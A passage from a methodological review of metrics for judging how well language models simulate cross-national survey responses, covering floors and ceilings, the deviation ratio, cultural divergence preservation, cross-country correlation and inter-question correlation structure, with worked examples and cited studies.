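The same thing happens with correlations. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the researchers split the respondents to a survey in half 1,000 times. On a measure involving ideology, the halves had an average correlation of 0.35 with each other, while a model trained on earlier survey data had a correlation of 0.47 with a half. This comparison favors the model because its prediction contains no sampling noise, while the other half of the sample does.

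The study gives the usual correction. If the halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the full sample is about $2r/(1+r)$, and the square root of that is the highest correlation we could expect from a noise-free prediction. For $r = 0.35$, the limit is about 0.72 against the full sample and 0.59 against a half. The model's correlation of 0.47 is below both limits.

A ceiling also has to come from a human sample the same size as the simulated one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which scores models on whole questionnaires, found that held-out people scored about 0.83, where 1 is perfect. But the held-out group had only 53 people, compared with 100 simulated respondents for each model, so 0.83 is probably somewhat too low a ceiling for the models.

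### A harder floor than uniform

Hu and colleagues chose a uniform floor because it represents knowing nothing and works for any number of options. They considered using the most common answer instead, but that requires some knowledge of the people surveyed. Their argument makes sense for a test of prediction, but the floor is a low standard for a country ranking because a model can beat it with general knowledge about people. Almost everyone says that family is important, so a model that says the same can beat a uniform answer in every country without resembling any one of them.

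Other floors test for other things. The *world average* tests whether the model is closer to a country than the average human is. A *shuffled* floor, based on the shuffling test by Sorensen and colleagues, tests whether the model has put its shares on the right options. Model M's corrected scores depend heavily on this choice:

| Floor (total variation) | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Highest |
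|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −6.00 | 0.04 | −0.50 | Y |
| World average | −0.67 | −0.72 | −1.69 | X |
| Model's own shares, shuffled | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.20 | Y |

When the world average is the floor, all three scores are negative because Model M is further from every country than the average is. The countries that Liu and colleagues called "under-aligned" are those with a negative score on this floor, and three of their models would have negative scores for every country.

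With only three countries, the world average is also an unusually hard floor to beat, since each country makes up a third of it. Leaving a country out of its own average multiplies every floor distance by 1.5, and Model M's scores become −0.11, −0.15 and −0.79. Their order stays the same because the factor is the same for every country. With 66 countries, the factor would be only 66/65.

With the shuffled floor, a uniform model scores exactly 0 with every country, because shuffling a uniform answer changes nothing. Country X's floor distance is also 0.40 instead of 0.05, which avoids the tiny denominator for Model M. But the floor now depends on the model. A model with more concentrated answers usually has a larger floor distance, so two models can be the same distance from a country and get different scores.

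A *midpoint* floor suits ordered scales, where a model can do well by always giving a neutral answer. It doesn't work with total variation here because a four-option question has no middle option, but Wasserstein distance can place the midpoint between "agree" and "disagree". With this floor and Wasserstein distance, Model M scores 0.45 for X, 0.65 for Y and 0.29 for Z. All three scores are positive because the midpoint, though a safe single answer, is a poor match for a whole distribution. With a uniform floor, the same distances give scores of −2.67, 0.60 and −1.50.

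When the prompt names a country, perhaps the most informative floor is the same model's score without the name, because the difference between the two scores shows what the name adds. Lee and colleagues report baselines that allow this comparison for American demographic groups. On questions from the General Social Survey, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average total variation distance was 0.169 with no description and 0.151 when the prompt named the group, a reduction of 11%. Naming the group reduced the distance by 24% on one of the Pew surveys, but increased it from 0.311 to 0.323 on another dataset. A uniform floor would have credited the model with all the general knowledge it had without the group's name.

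*Plausible but Not Valid* sets a still harder test by comparing language models with statistical models that generate answers from patterns in human data. A language model that can't beat these statistical models adds nothing to the data they were built from. This comparison is too demanding for a language model that has seen none of the survey, but fair for one trained on it.

### The deviation ratio

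Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, developed their own correction after noticing that models seemed to portray every country as having much the same moderate culture. They tested five American and five Chinese models on 20 countries, using the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 100.

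Each prompt told the model to answer as an average person from a named country. The researchers asked about every country three times in each of the countries' 20 main languages, at a temperature of 0. The results therefore show how well the models imitate countries, but not which country a model resembles by default.

By the raw difference between the models' scores and the published ones, India was the best match. Sukiennik and colleagues considered this incidental because India is close to the average of all the countries. They therefore introduced the *deviation ratio*. In simplified notation, with $g_d$ for the country's published score on dimension $d$, $\bar g_d$ for the average of all countries and $m_d$ for the model's score, the printed formula is

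$$DR = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_d |g_d - \bar g_d|}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_d |m_d - g_d|}$$

The United States came first with 1.99, far ahead of Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), and India and Spain (both 1.02). China had 0.87, and Bangladesh came last with 0.59.

#### The formula and its description

The formula doesn't match the paper's description of it. In the formula, the numerator is the country's distance from the world average, but in the text, it is the distance between the *model's* answers and the world average. A model that gives the world average for every country would score 1 everywhere by the formula, because the numerator and denominator would be equal, but 0 everywhere by the description, because the numerator would be 0.

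The published results fit the formula better. Sukiennik and colleagues plotted the two quantities for each country and found a strong linear relationship, except for the United States. They also found that the models' scores for different countries were very close together. If the top line had measured the models' distance from the average, it would have been nearly the same for every country, with little variation for the difference from the published scores to follow.

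The deviation ratio (DR) can be converted to the earlier corrected score by taking the world average as the floor and a perfect match as the ceiling. The corrected score is then $1 - 1/DR$, which is 0.50 for the United States, 0.12 for Germany, 0.02 for India and −0.69 for Bangladesh. It is easier to average than the ratio because it can't exceed 1, while the ratio grows without limit as a model approaches a perfect match.

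Fifteen of the 20 countries have ratios below 1, meaning the models did worse on them than if they had ignored the country in the prompt and given the world average each time. Part of the shortfall comes from including each country in the world average it is compared with. Leaving it out would raise every ratio by about 5% and bring the Philippines and France just above 1, but the other 13 countries would still be below 1.

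The ratio also ranked the models differently from the raw difference, and Sukiennik and colleagues take this as a reason to use the ratio to compare models as well. Under the printed formula, the two measures must rank the models the same way for any single country, because the numerator doesn't depend on the model. The order can change only when the ratios are averaged over countries, because a few very close matches, such as those with the United States, then have a large effect on the average.

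#### A model that always answers in the middle

A ratio of 1 is the right neutral value only for a model whose default answer is the world average. Sukiennik and colleagues write that the models' scores were close to the middle of the range on nearly every dimension, which may differ from the world average. Suppose the world average on a dimension is 65 and a model answers 50 for every country, so its answers contain no information about any particular country. A country at 45 is 20 points from the average and 5 from the model's answer, so the model's ratio is 4. A country at 85 is also 20 points from the average but 35 from the model's answer, so the ratio is 0.57.

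This could explain some of the American lead if the United States departs from the average in the same direction as the models' usual answers. The lead could also reflect real knowledge, and the paper reports strong correlations between a country's ratio and both its GDP and the amount of web content in its main language. One could separate these explanations by calculating each country's ratio for a model that always answers 50, or for the models' own average across all the countries they were asked to imitate.

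The questionnaire's scoring adds another uncertainty because the formula for each dimension includes a constant that researchers can use to move scores into a convenient range. Shifting the model's scores but not the published country scores can change which country is closest to the model. For example, if two countries score 40 and 60, a model that scores 48 is closer to the first, but adding 5 to its score puts it closer to the second. Shifting both sets of scores equally would not change the closest country.

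#### Does the ratio favour unusual countries?

The deviation ratio is designed to give more credit for matching a country with unusual answers. If a model misses two countries by 10 points each, it gets a ratio of 1 for a country 10 points from the world average and 3 for a country 30 points away. Whether this is fair depends on where the errors come from.

Suppose a model's answers depart from the average in the right direction for each country, but only half as far as they should. Its error is then 5 points for the first country and 15 for the second, and both have a ratio of 2. The ratio treats the two countries fairly here, whereas the raw difference would favour the typical one. If we add 10 points of error unrelated to the country, perhaps from the wording of the prompt, the errors become 15 and 25 points, and the ratios 0.67 and 1.20. The unusual country now scores higher, although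 the model captures both countries' departures from the average equally well. A country very close to the average scores worst. If it is 4 points from the average, an error of 6 points on a 100-point scale gives a ratio of only 0.67.

Real models do seem to make larger errors for unusual countries, which offsets at least some of this advantage. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5 and three newer models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour in various situations. Errors tended to be larger for societies with more unusual norms. This held even after the researchers removed the overall difference in level between the estimates and the survey for each society. The same step would also correct much of the problem with the constant in Hofstede's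 scores.

The ranking by Sukiennik and colleagues doesn't depend only on how unusual a country is either, since India came fourth despite being close to the average. But the ratio allows a fair comparison only if the error grows in proportion to a country's distance from the average, and a tendency to grow with distance doesn't establish that. Plotting the ratio against that distance would show how much of the bias remains.

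## Measuring whether differences between countries are reproduced

The scores so far measure how close a model is to one country at a time, and averaging them over countries doesn't show whether the model reproduces the differences between them. Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as people in Countries X, Y and Z would, and it gives the world average each time. By total variation, its average similarity to the three countries is 0.77. A second model gets every difference between the countries exactly right, but for each country it puts "agree strongly" 25 percentage points too low and "agree" 25 points too high. Its average similarity is 0.75, so it ranks below the first model, which reproduces none of the differences.

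Testing whether a model reproduces differences between countries usually requires a separate distribution of its answers for each country. Most of the measures below therefore apply to answers from prompts that name a country, not to a model's default answers.

### Putting the wrong country in the prompt

The simplest test is to swap the country in the prompt for another. If the model uses the country's name, its answers should match the original country less well after the swap. Cao, Liu and colleagues tried this with seven models in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They asked the models how someone from a named country would answer WVS questions, read the probabilities of the answer letters, and repeated the test with randomly chosen countries in the prompts.

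Vicuna-7B, a small post-trained model, had an average similarity to the real answers of 0.749 with the right country and 0.748 with a random one. Nearly all of its similarity therefore came from how people answer in general. For the other six models, the right-country score minus the random-country score ranged from −0.002 to 0.014.

The researchers then trained each model on the real distributions for 46 countries and 150 questions, and tested it on new countries, new questions or both. The table shows the average similarity for three of the models.

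| | Before: right country | Before: random country | After: right country | After: random country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.808 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

After training, the gap was between 0.015 and 0.037 for all seven models, so the country's name mattered more than before. But much of the improvement was unrelated to the country, since between about half and nine tenths of it, depending on the model, remained when the prompt named the wrong country.

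What the models learned about countries also carried over poorly to new questions. Naming the wrong country worsened the post-trained Llama model's score by about 0.056 on questions from the training set, even though the test countries were new, but by only 0.020 to 0.032 on new questions. All the models' predictions, before and after training, still varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

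Squared distance shows exactly what the swap measures. Let $m_c$ be the model's distribution for country $c$ and $p_c$ the country's own, with $\bar m$ and $\bar p$ their averages over $n$ countries. If the replacement is drawn at random from the whole list, the average squared distance rises by

$$\text{cost of swapping} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}(m_c-\bar m)\cdot(p_c-\bar p)$$

This is twice the average shared departure, except that the model's departures are measured from its own average instead of the world average. An error that the model makes for every country therefore cancels out. In the opening example, the swapping cost is 0.14 for both the model with the 25-point error and a perfect model, and 0 for the model that always gives the world average.

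### Cultural divergence preservation

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues measure the size of the differences directly. For each question, they take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and the average of all the countries. The mean over all countries $C$ and questions $Q$ is the *cultural divergence*:

$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{c \in C} JSD\big(p_{c,q},\,\bar p_q\big)$$

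*Cultural divergence preservation* is the cultural divergence between a model's simulated countries, as a percentage of that between the real countries. The model makes countries too similar if the score is below 100%, which the researchers call flattening, and too different if it is above 100%, which they call caricature.

The WVS part of the study used six questions and six countries: Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The human cultural divergence was 0.022. Applying the survey's weights changed it by less than 1%.

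Before testing any models, Chae and colleagues altered the human data to see how the usual distances would change. They replaced every country's distribution with the average, which removes all differences between countries. The resulting error is, by definition, the human cultural divergence, which was 0.022. This is only 9.3% of 0.235, the median error across the models and prompts they later tested. A model could therefore lose all national differences and still score better overall by improving slightly elsewhere.

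For small differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like a squared distance, so swapping countries would worsen even a perfect model's score by only about 0.04, twice 0.022. The two studies used different questions and countries, but the comparison suggests that the gaps of 0.015 to 0.037 after training are larger than they look.

The percentages can also be misread, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues moved every country 20% of the way towards the average, 62% of the divergence remained, not 80%. A value of 25% means that the differences are roughly half their real size.

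#### Three ways of prompting

Chae and colleagues then tested four open models on the WVS questions and on a personality questionnaire, simulating 300 people per country with each of three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the country. The second expanded a short description of a person into a character from that country. The third listed dozens of traits, from education and religion to exercise habits.

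The prompts with many traits did best by the usual measures, with the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. Yet they reproduced only 14–59% of the divergence between countries in the human answers (14–28% on the WVS). Prompts that gave only the country exaggerated it, producing 184–501% of the human level (184–461% on the WVS). The expanded characters came closest to the human level, at 44–99%.

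The flattening may have occurred because the researchers drew the traits from a fixed list without regard to country, which gave every country much the same mix of people. They acknowledge that it could reflect the design of the prompts more than a limit of the models.

The exaggeration probably comes partly from models concentrating on one answer for each country. If a model answers "agree" for everyone in Country X, "agree strongly" for everyone in Country Y and "disagree strongly" for everyone in Country Z, its cultural divergence is 0.46, compared with 0.06 for the real countries, a score of about 750%. A model can produce this score without overestimating how far apart the countries are on average, because it has removed the overlap between their answers.

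*When Synthetic Users Fail* also finds that models exaggerate differences between groups, using another measure: the share of variation in answers that a person's group explains. It grouped people by country for the WVS and by traits such as political leaning for an American survey. The models overstated this share for nearly every combination of question and group. In the most striking American case, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

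This measure also rises when answers within each group become more alike. For the invented countries, with the options numbered from 1 to 4, country explains 15% of the variation in answers. If a model halved the differences between the countries' averages but kept only a fifth of the spread within each country, country would explain 52%. A researcher who compared averages would conclude that the model understates the differences between countries, while one who compared shares of variation would conclude that it exaggerates them.

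Real models may well do both at once. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a cultural map and found that naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's position, but consistently not far enough. The simulated answers were also much more concentrated than people's.

#### Blindness to direction

Cultural divergence preservation does not measure whether the right countries differ in the right way. If a model gave Country Y's answers for Country Z and Country Z's for Country Y, it would score a perfect 100%. Chae and colleagues state this limitation and suggest using a distance that respects the order of the options, or checking the order of the countries. Changing the distance alone would not be enough, because the formula never compares a simulated country with its real counterpart. Swapping two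 countries' distributions leaves the average over countries unchanged for any distance.

### Correlation and compression

Correlation depends on direction, and researchers calculate it in two ways. A correlation across topics shows whether a model favours the same things as a given country's respondents, while a correlation across countries shows whether the model ranks the countries correctly on a given topic.

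In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models to imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write down the responses, using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Another model labelled each response as for or against. The share in favour is the topic's *value polarity score*. The researchers then measured the correlation across topics between these scores and the share in favour among real people. The highest correlations between a model and a population were around 0.4.

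That correlation is low, because the countries in the study mostly had correlations of 0.7 to 0.95 with one another. Some topics are popular almost everywhere and others almost nowhere, so even a high correlation with Denmark would not show that a model had picked up anything specifically Danish. One remedy is to subtract each topic's average across countries before calculating the correlation. Rystrøm and colleagues instead compared each model's correlation with the United States to its correlation with the places where the test language is spoken. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to the United States, but in Portuguese none were.

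Noise also lowers these correlations. When the researchers resampled the human answers, the results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The models' repeated answers agreed less than that, especially in languages other than English, which limits how closely they can match a country's answers.

#### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues is the clearest use of correlation across countries, because it measures the size of the differences separately from their pattern. The four models estimated each society's average rating of each of 150 scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral. *Compression* is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. A value of 1 means the differences are the right size. *Cross-cultural accuracy* is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages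 across societies. The researchers calculated both measures for each scenario, then averaged each measure across scenarios.

| | Compression | Corrected for noise | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The corrections matter because a typical average came from only 54 ratings. Random error makes societies look more different than they are, and it also weakens any correlation. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents into two halves. Errors in one half have nothing to do with errors in the other, so the covariance between the halves' averages, $h_1$ and $h_2$, contains only real variation. Its square root replaces the survey's standard deviation:

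$$\text{corrected compression} = \frac{SD(\text{model})}{\sqrt{\text{Cov}(h_1,h_2)}}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_{\text{survey}}\,R_{\text{model}}}}$$

$R_{\text{survey}}$ and $R_{\text{model}}$ are reliabilities, which measure how well repeated measurements agree. The survey's reliability is estimated from the two halves of respondents, and the model's from repeated answers. Correcting for reliability made both results look slightly better but did not change the conclusion. Differences between societies were about half as large in the models' answers as in the survey, and the models' answers were a poor guide to which societies were stricter.

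The weak correlation is a bigger problem than the compression. If estimates have a correlation of $r$ with the true values, their squared error is smallest when their spread is $r$ times the true spread. At correlations of 0.26 to 0.40, minimizing that error would mean making the societies even more alike than these models did. Stretching the differences to their full size would therefore make the estimates worse.

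Accuracy varied greatly with the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Prompts in local languages, which the researchers tried for 16 societies, raised the models' correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. They also made the predicted differences between societies larger, but the extra variation matched the real differences more closely for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

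Splitting the sample can't correct for unrepresentative respondents. The samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of each society's respondents were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the average correlation only slightly, from 0.28 with the general prompt to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. In a comparison with people's actual ratings in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

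#### What correlation ignores

Correlation across countries does not measure the overall level of the answers or the size of the differences. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages for the 27 EU countries correlated at 0.653 with the real averages on one outcome but were too low overall. The paper warns against confusing success at reproducing the pattern across countries with success at matching the overall level.

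The next table compares the measures on hypothetical models that answer for Countries X, Y and Z. Similarity is one minus the total variation distance, the swapping measure uses squared distance, and the correlation is between the countries' average answers.

| Model's answers | Average similarity | Cost of swapping | Divergence preserved | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 0.14 | 100% | 1.00 |
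| World average for every country | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0% | Undefined |
| Same 25-point error in every country | 0.75 | 0.14 | 112% | 1.00 |
| Halfway between the country and the average | 0.89 | 0.07 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Countries Y and Z exchanged | 0.72 | −0.03 | 100% | −0.71 |
| One answer per country | 0.47 | 0.35 | 750% | 0.83 |

Three quite different models each have a correlation of 1, and even the model that gives everyone in a country the same answer has a correlation of 0.83. With so few countries, one unusual country can largely determine the correlation.

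A negative correlation can come from a model misreading the answer scale rather than from mistaken beliefs about countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models simulate respondents from 30 countries on 42 European Social Survey questions. Most prompts gave the scale only as numbers, such as 0–10. On some questions where higher numbers meant less of something, the simulated answers ranked the countries backwards. Describing the ends of the scale in words fixed this.

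Wang also tested one of the models with and without the country's name in the prompt. When the prompt described only a respondent's age and sex, the median correlation across countries was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and adding more detail about the person did not consistently raise it further.

Even so, 0.52 is a modest result. Wang also predicted each country's result without a language model, by averaging the survey results of its neighbours. These predictions ranked the countries about as well as the models did and were closer to the countries' actual levels. The neighbour averages have an advantage because they come from the same survey, but the comparison shows how much of the pattern geography alone can reproduce.

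### Links between questions

A model could match every country's distribution of answers on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose two countries are surveyed on the same two statements, and half the people in each country agree with each statement. In the first country, the same people agree with both statements, while in the second, everyone who agrees with one rejects the other. The distance between the countries' answer distributions is zero on both questions, but the correlation between the questions is 1 in the first country and −1 in the second.

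Libovický tests for this in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech. Each run put the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and Libovický counted it as one respondent. This made it possible to calculate the correlation between every pair of questions, across runs for a model and across people for a country. If $C^m$ and $C^c$ are the resulting tables of correlations, the *self-correlation distance* is the overall size of the difference between them:

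$$d_{SC} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(C^m_{ij} - C^c_{ij}\big)^2}$$

With 143 questions, sampling error alone would produce larger values than those published, so the published values must be scaled down, and only their relative sizes are informative.

Libovický also compared six countries with one another, which provides a human baseline for the models' distances. The table shows English-language results for Mistral 7B, compared with Americans' answers. Squared difference is the average squared gap between mean answers, with every scale running from 0 to 1.

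| | Squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one most likely run, reasons first | 0.188 | Cannot be calculated |
| Mistral, sampled runs, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, sampled runs, reasons first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.79 |
| United States and Iran | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| Range over all pairs of the six countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.64–0.95 |

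Libovický had Mistral give reasons before each answer and sampled many runs. In this setting, Mistral's average answers were about as close to Americans' as the average answers of people in another Western country are. No other model or setting came closer. But Mistral's self-correlation distance was 1.62, far greater than the distance between any two of the six countries, and each of its answers predicted its other answers much better than a person's answers predict each other.

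If a model's answers to different questions were completely uncorrelated, its distance from a country would equal the overall strength of the correlations in that country's own answers, which Libovický gives as 1.66 for the United States. Assuming Mistral's distance is on the same scale, Mistral matched the correlations in American answers hardly better than such a model would.

Some of the distance may be noise. Libovický had answers from 2,596 Americans, and if the model was run fewer times, its answers would show larger chance correlations. Asking the questions in a single conversation may also have strengthened the correlations, because the model's earlier answers were in the context. LLaMA 3 was within the human range when it gave only a number, at a distance of 0.93 from China, though its answers were only weakly correlated with one another, as were those of Chinese respondents.

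The same experiment gives strong reason not to rely on greedy decoding. When Mistral gave its reasons before answering, its most likely answers from a single run had a squared difference of 0.188 from Americans' answers, nearly three times the largest gap between two countries. Sampling reduced this to 0.022. It also lowered the squared difference in all eight English combinations of model and prompt, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in seven. The squared difference took about 100 runs to settle and the divergence several hundred, while most of the earlier studies Libovický lists used one to ten runs.

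Williams and colleagues found a similar conflict between matching answers and matching structure. They made a small model answer as one of ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans and conservatives, either by naming the group in the prompt or by using a version of the model trained on Reddit posts by the group's members. The trained versions matched the groups' answers to single questions better.

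Williams and colleagues then calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions were correlated, and compared the pattern of correlations with the human one. This time, naming the group in the prompt did better. Its pattern had a correlation of 0.158 with the human pattern, compared with 0.090 for the trained versions. Both were close to the floor of about 0, found by shuffling the human averages, and far from the ceiling of 0.999, found by comparing two halves of the human sample. When they compared the patterns by the average error in the correlations instead, the trained versions were slightly closer to people.
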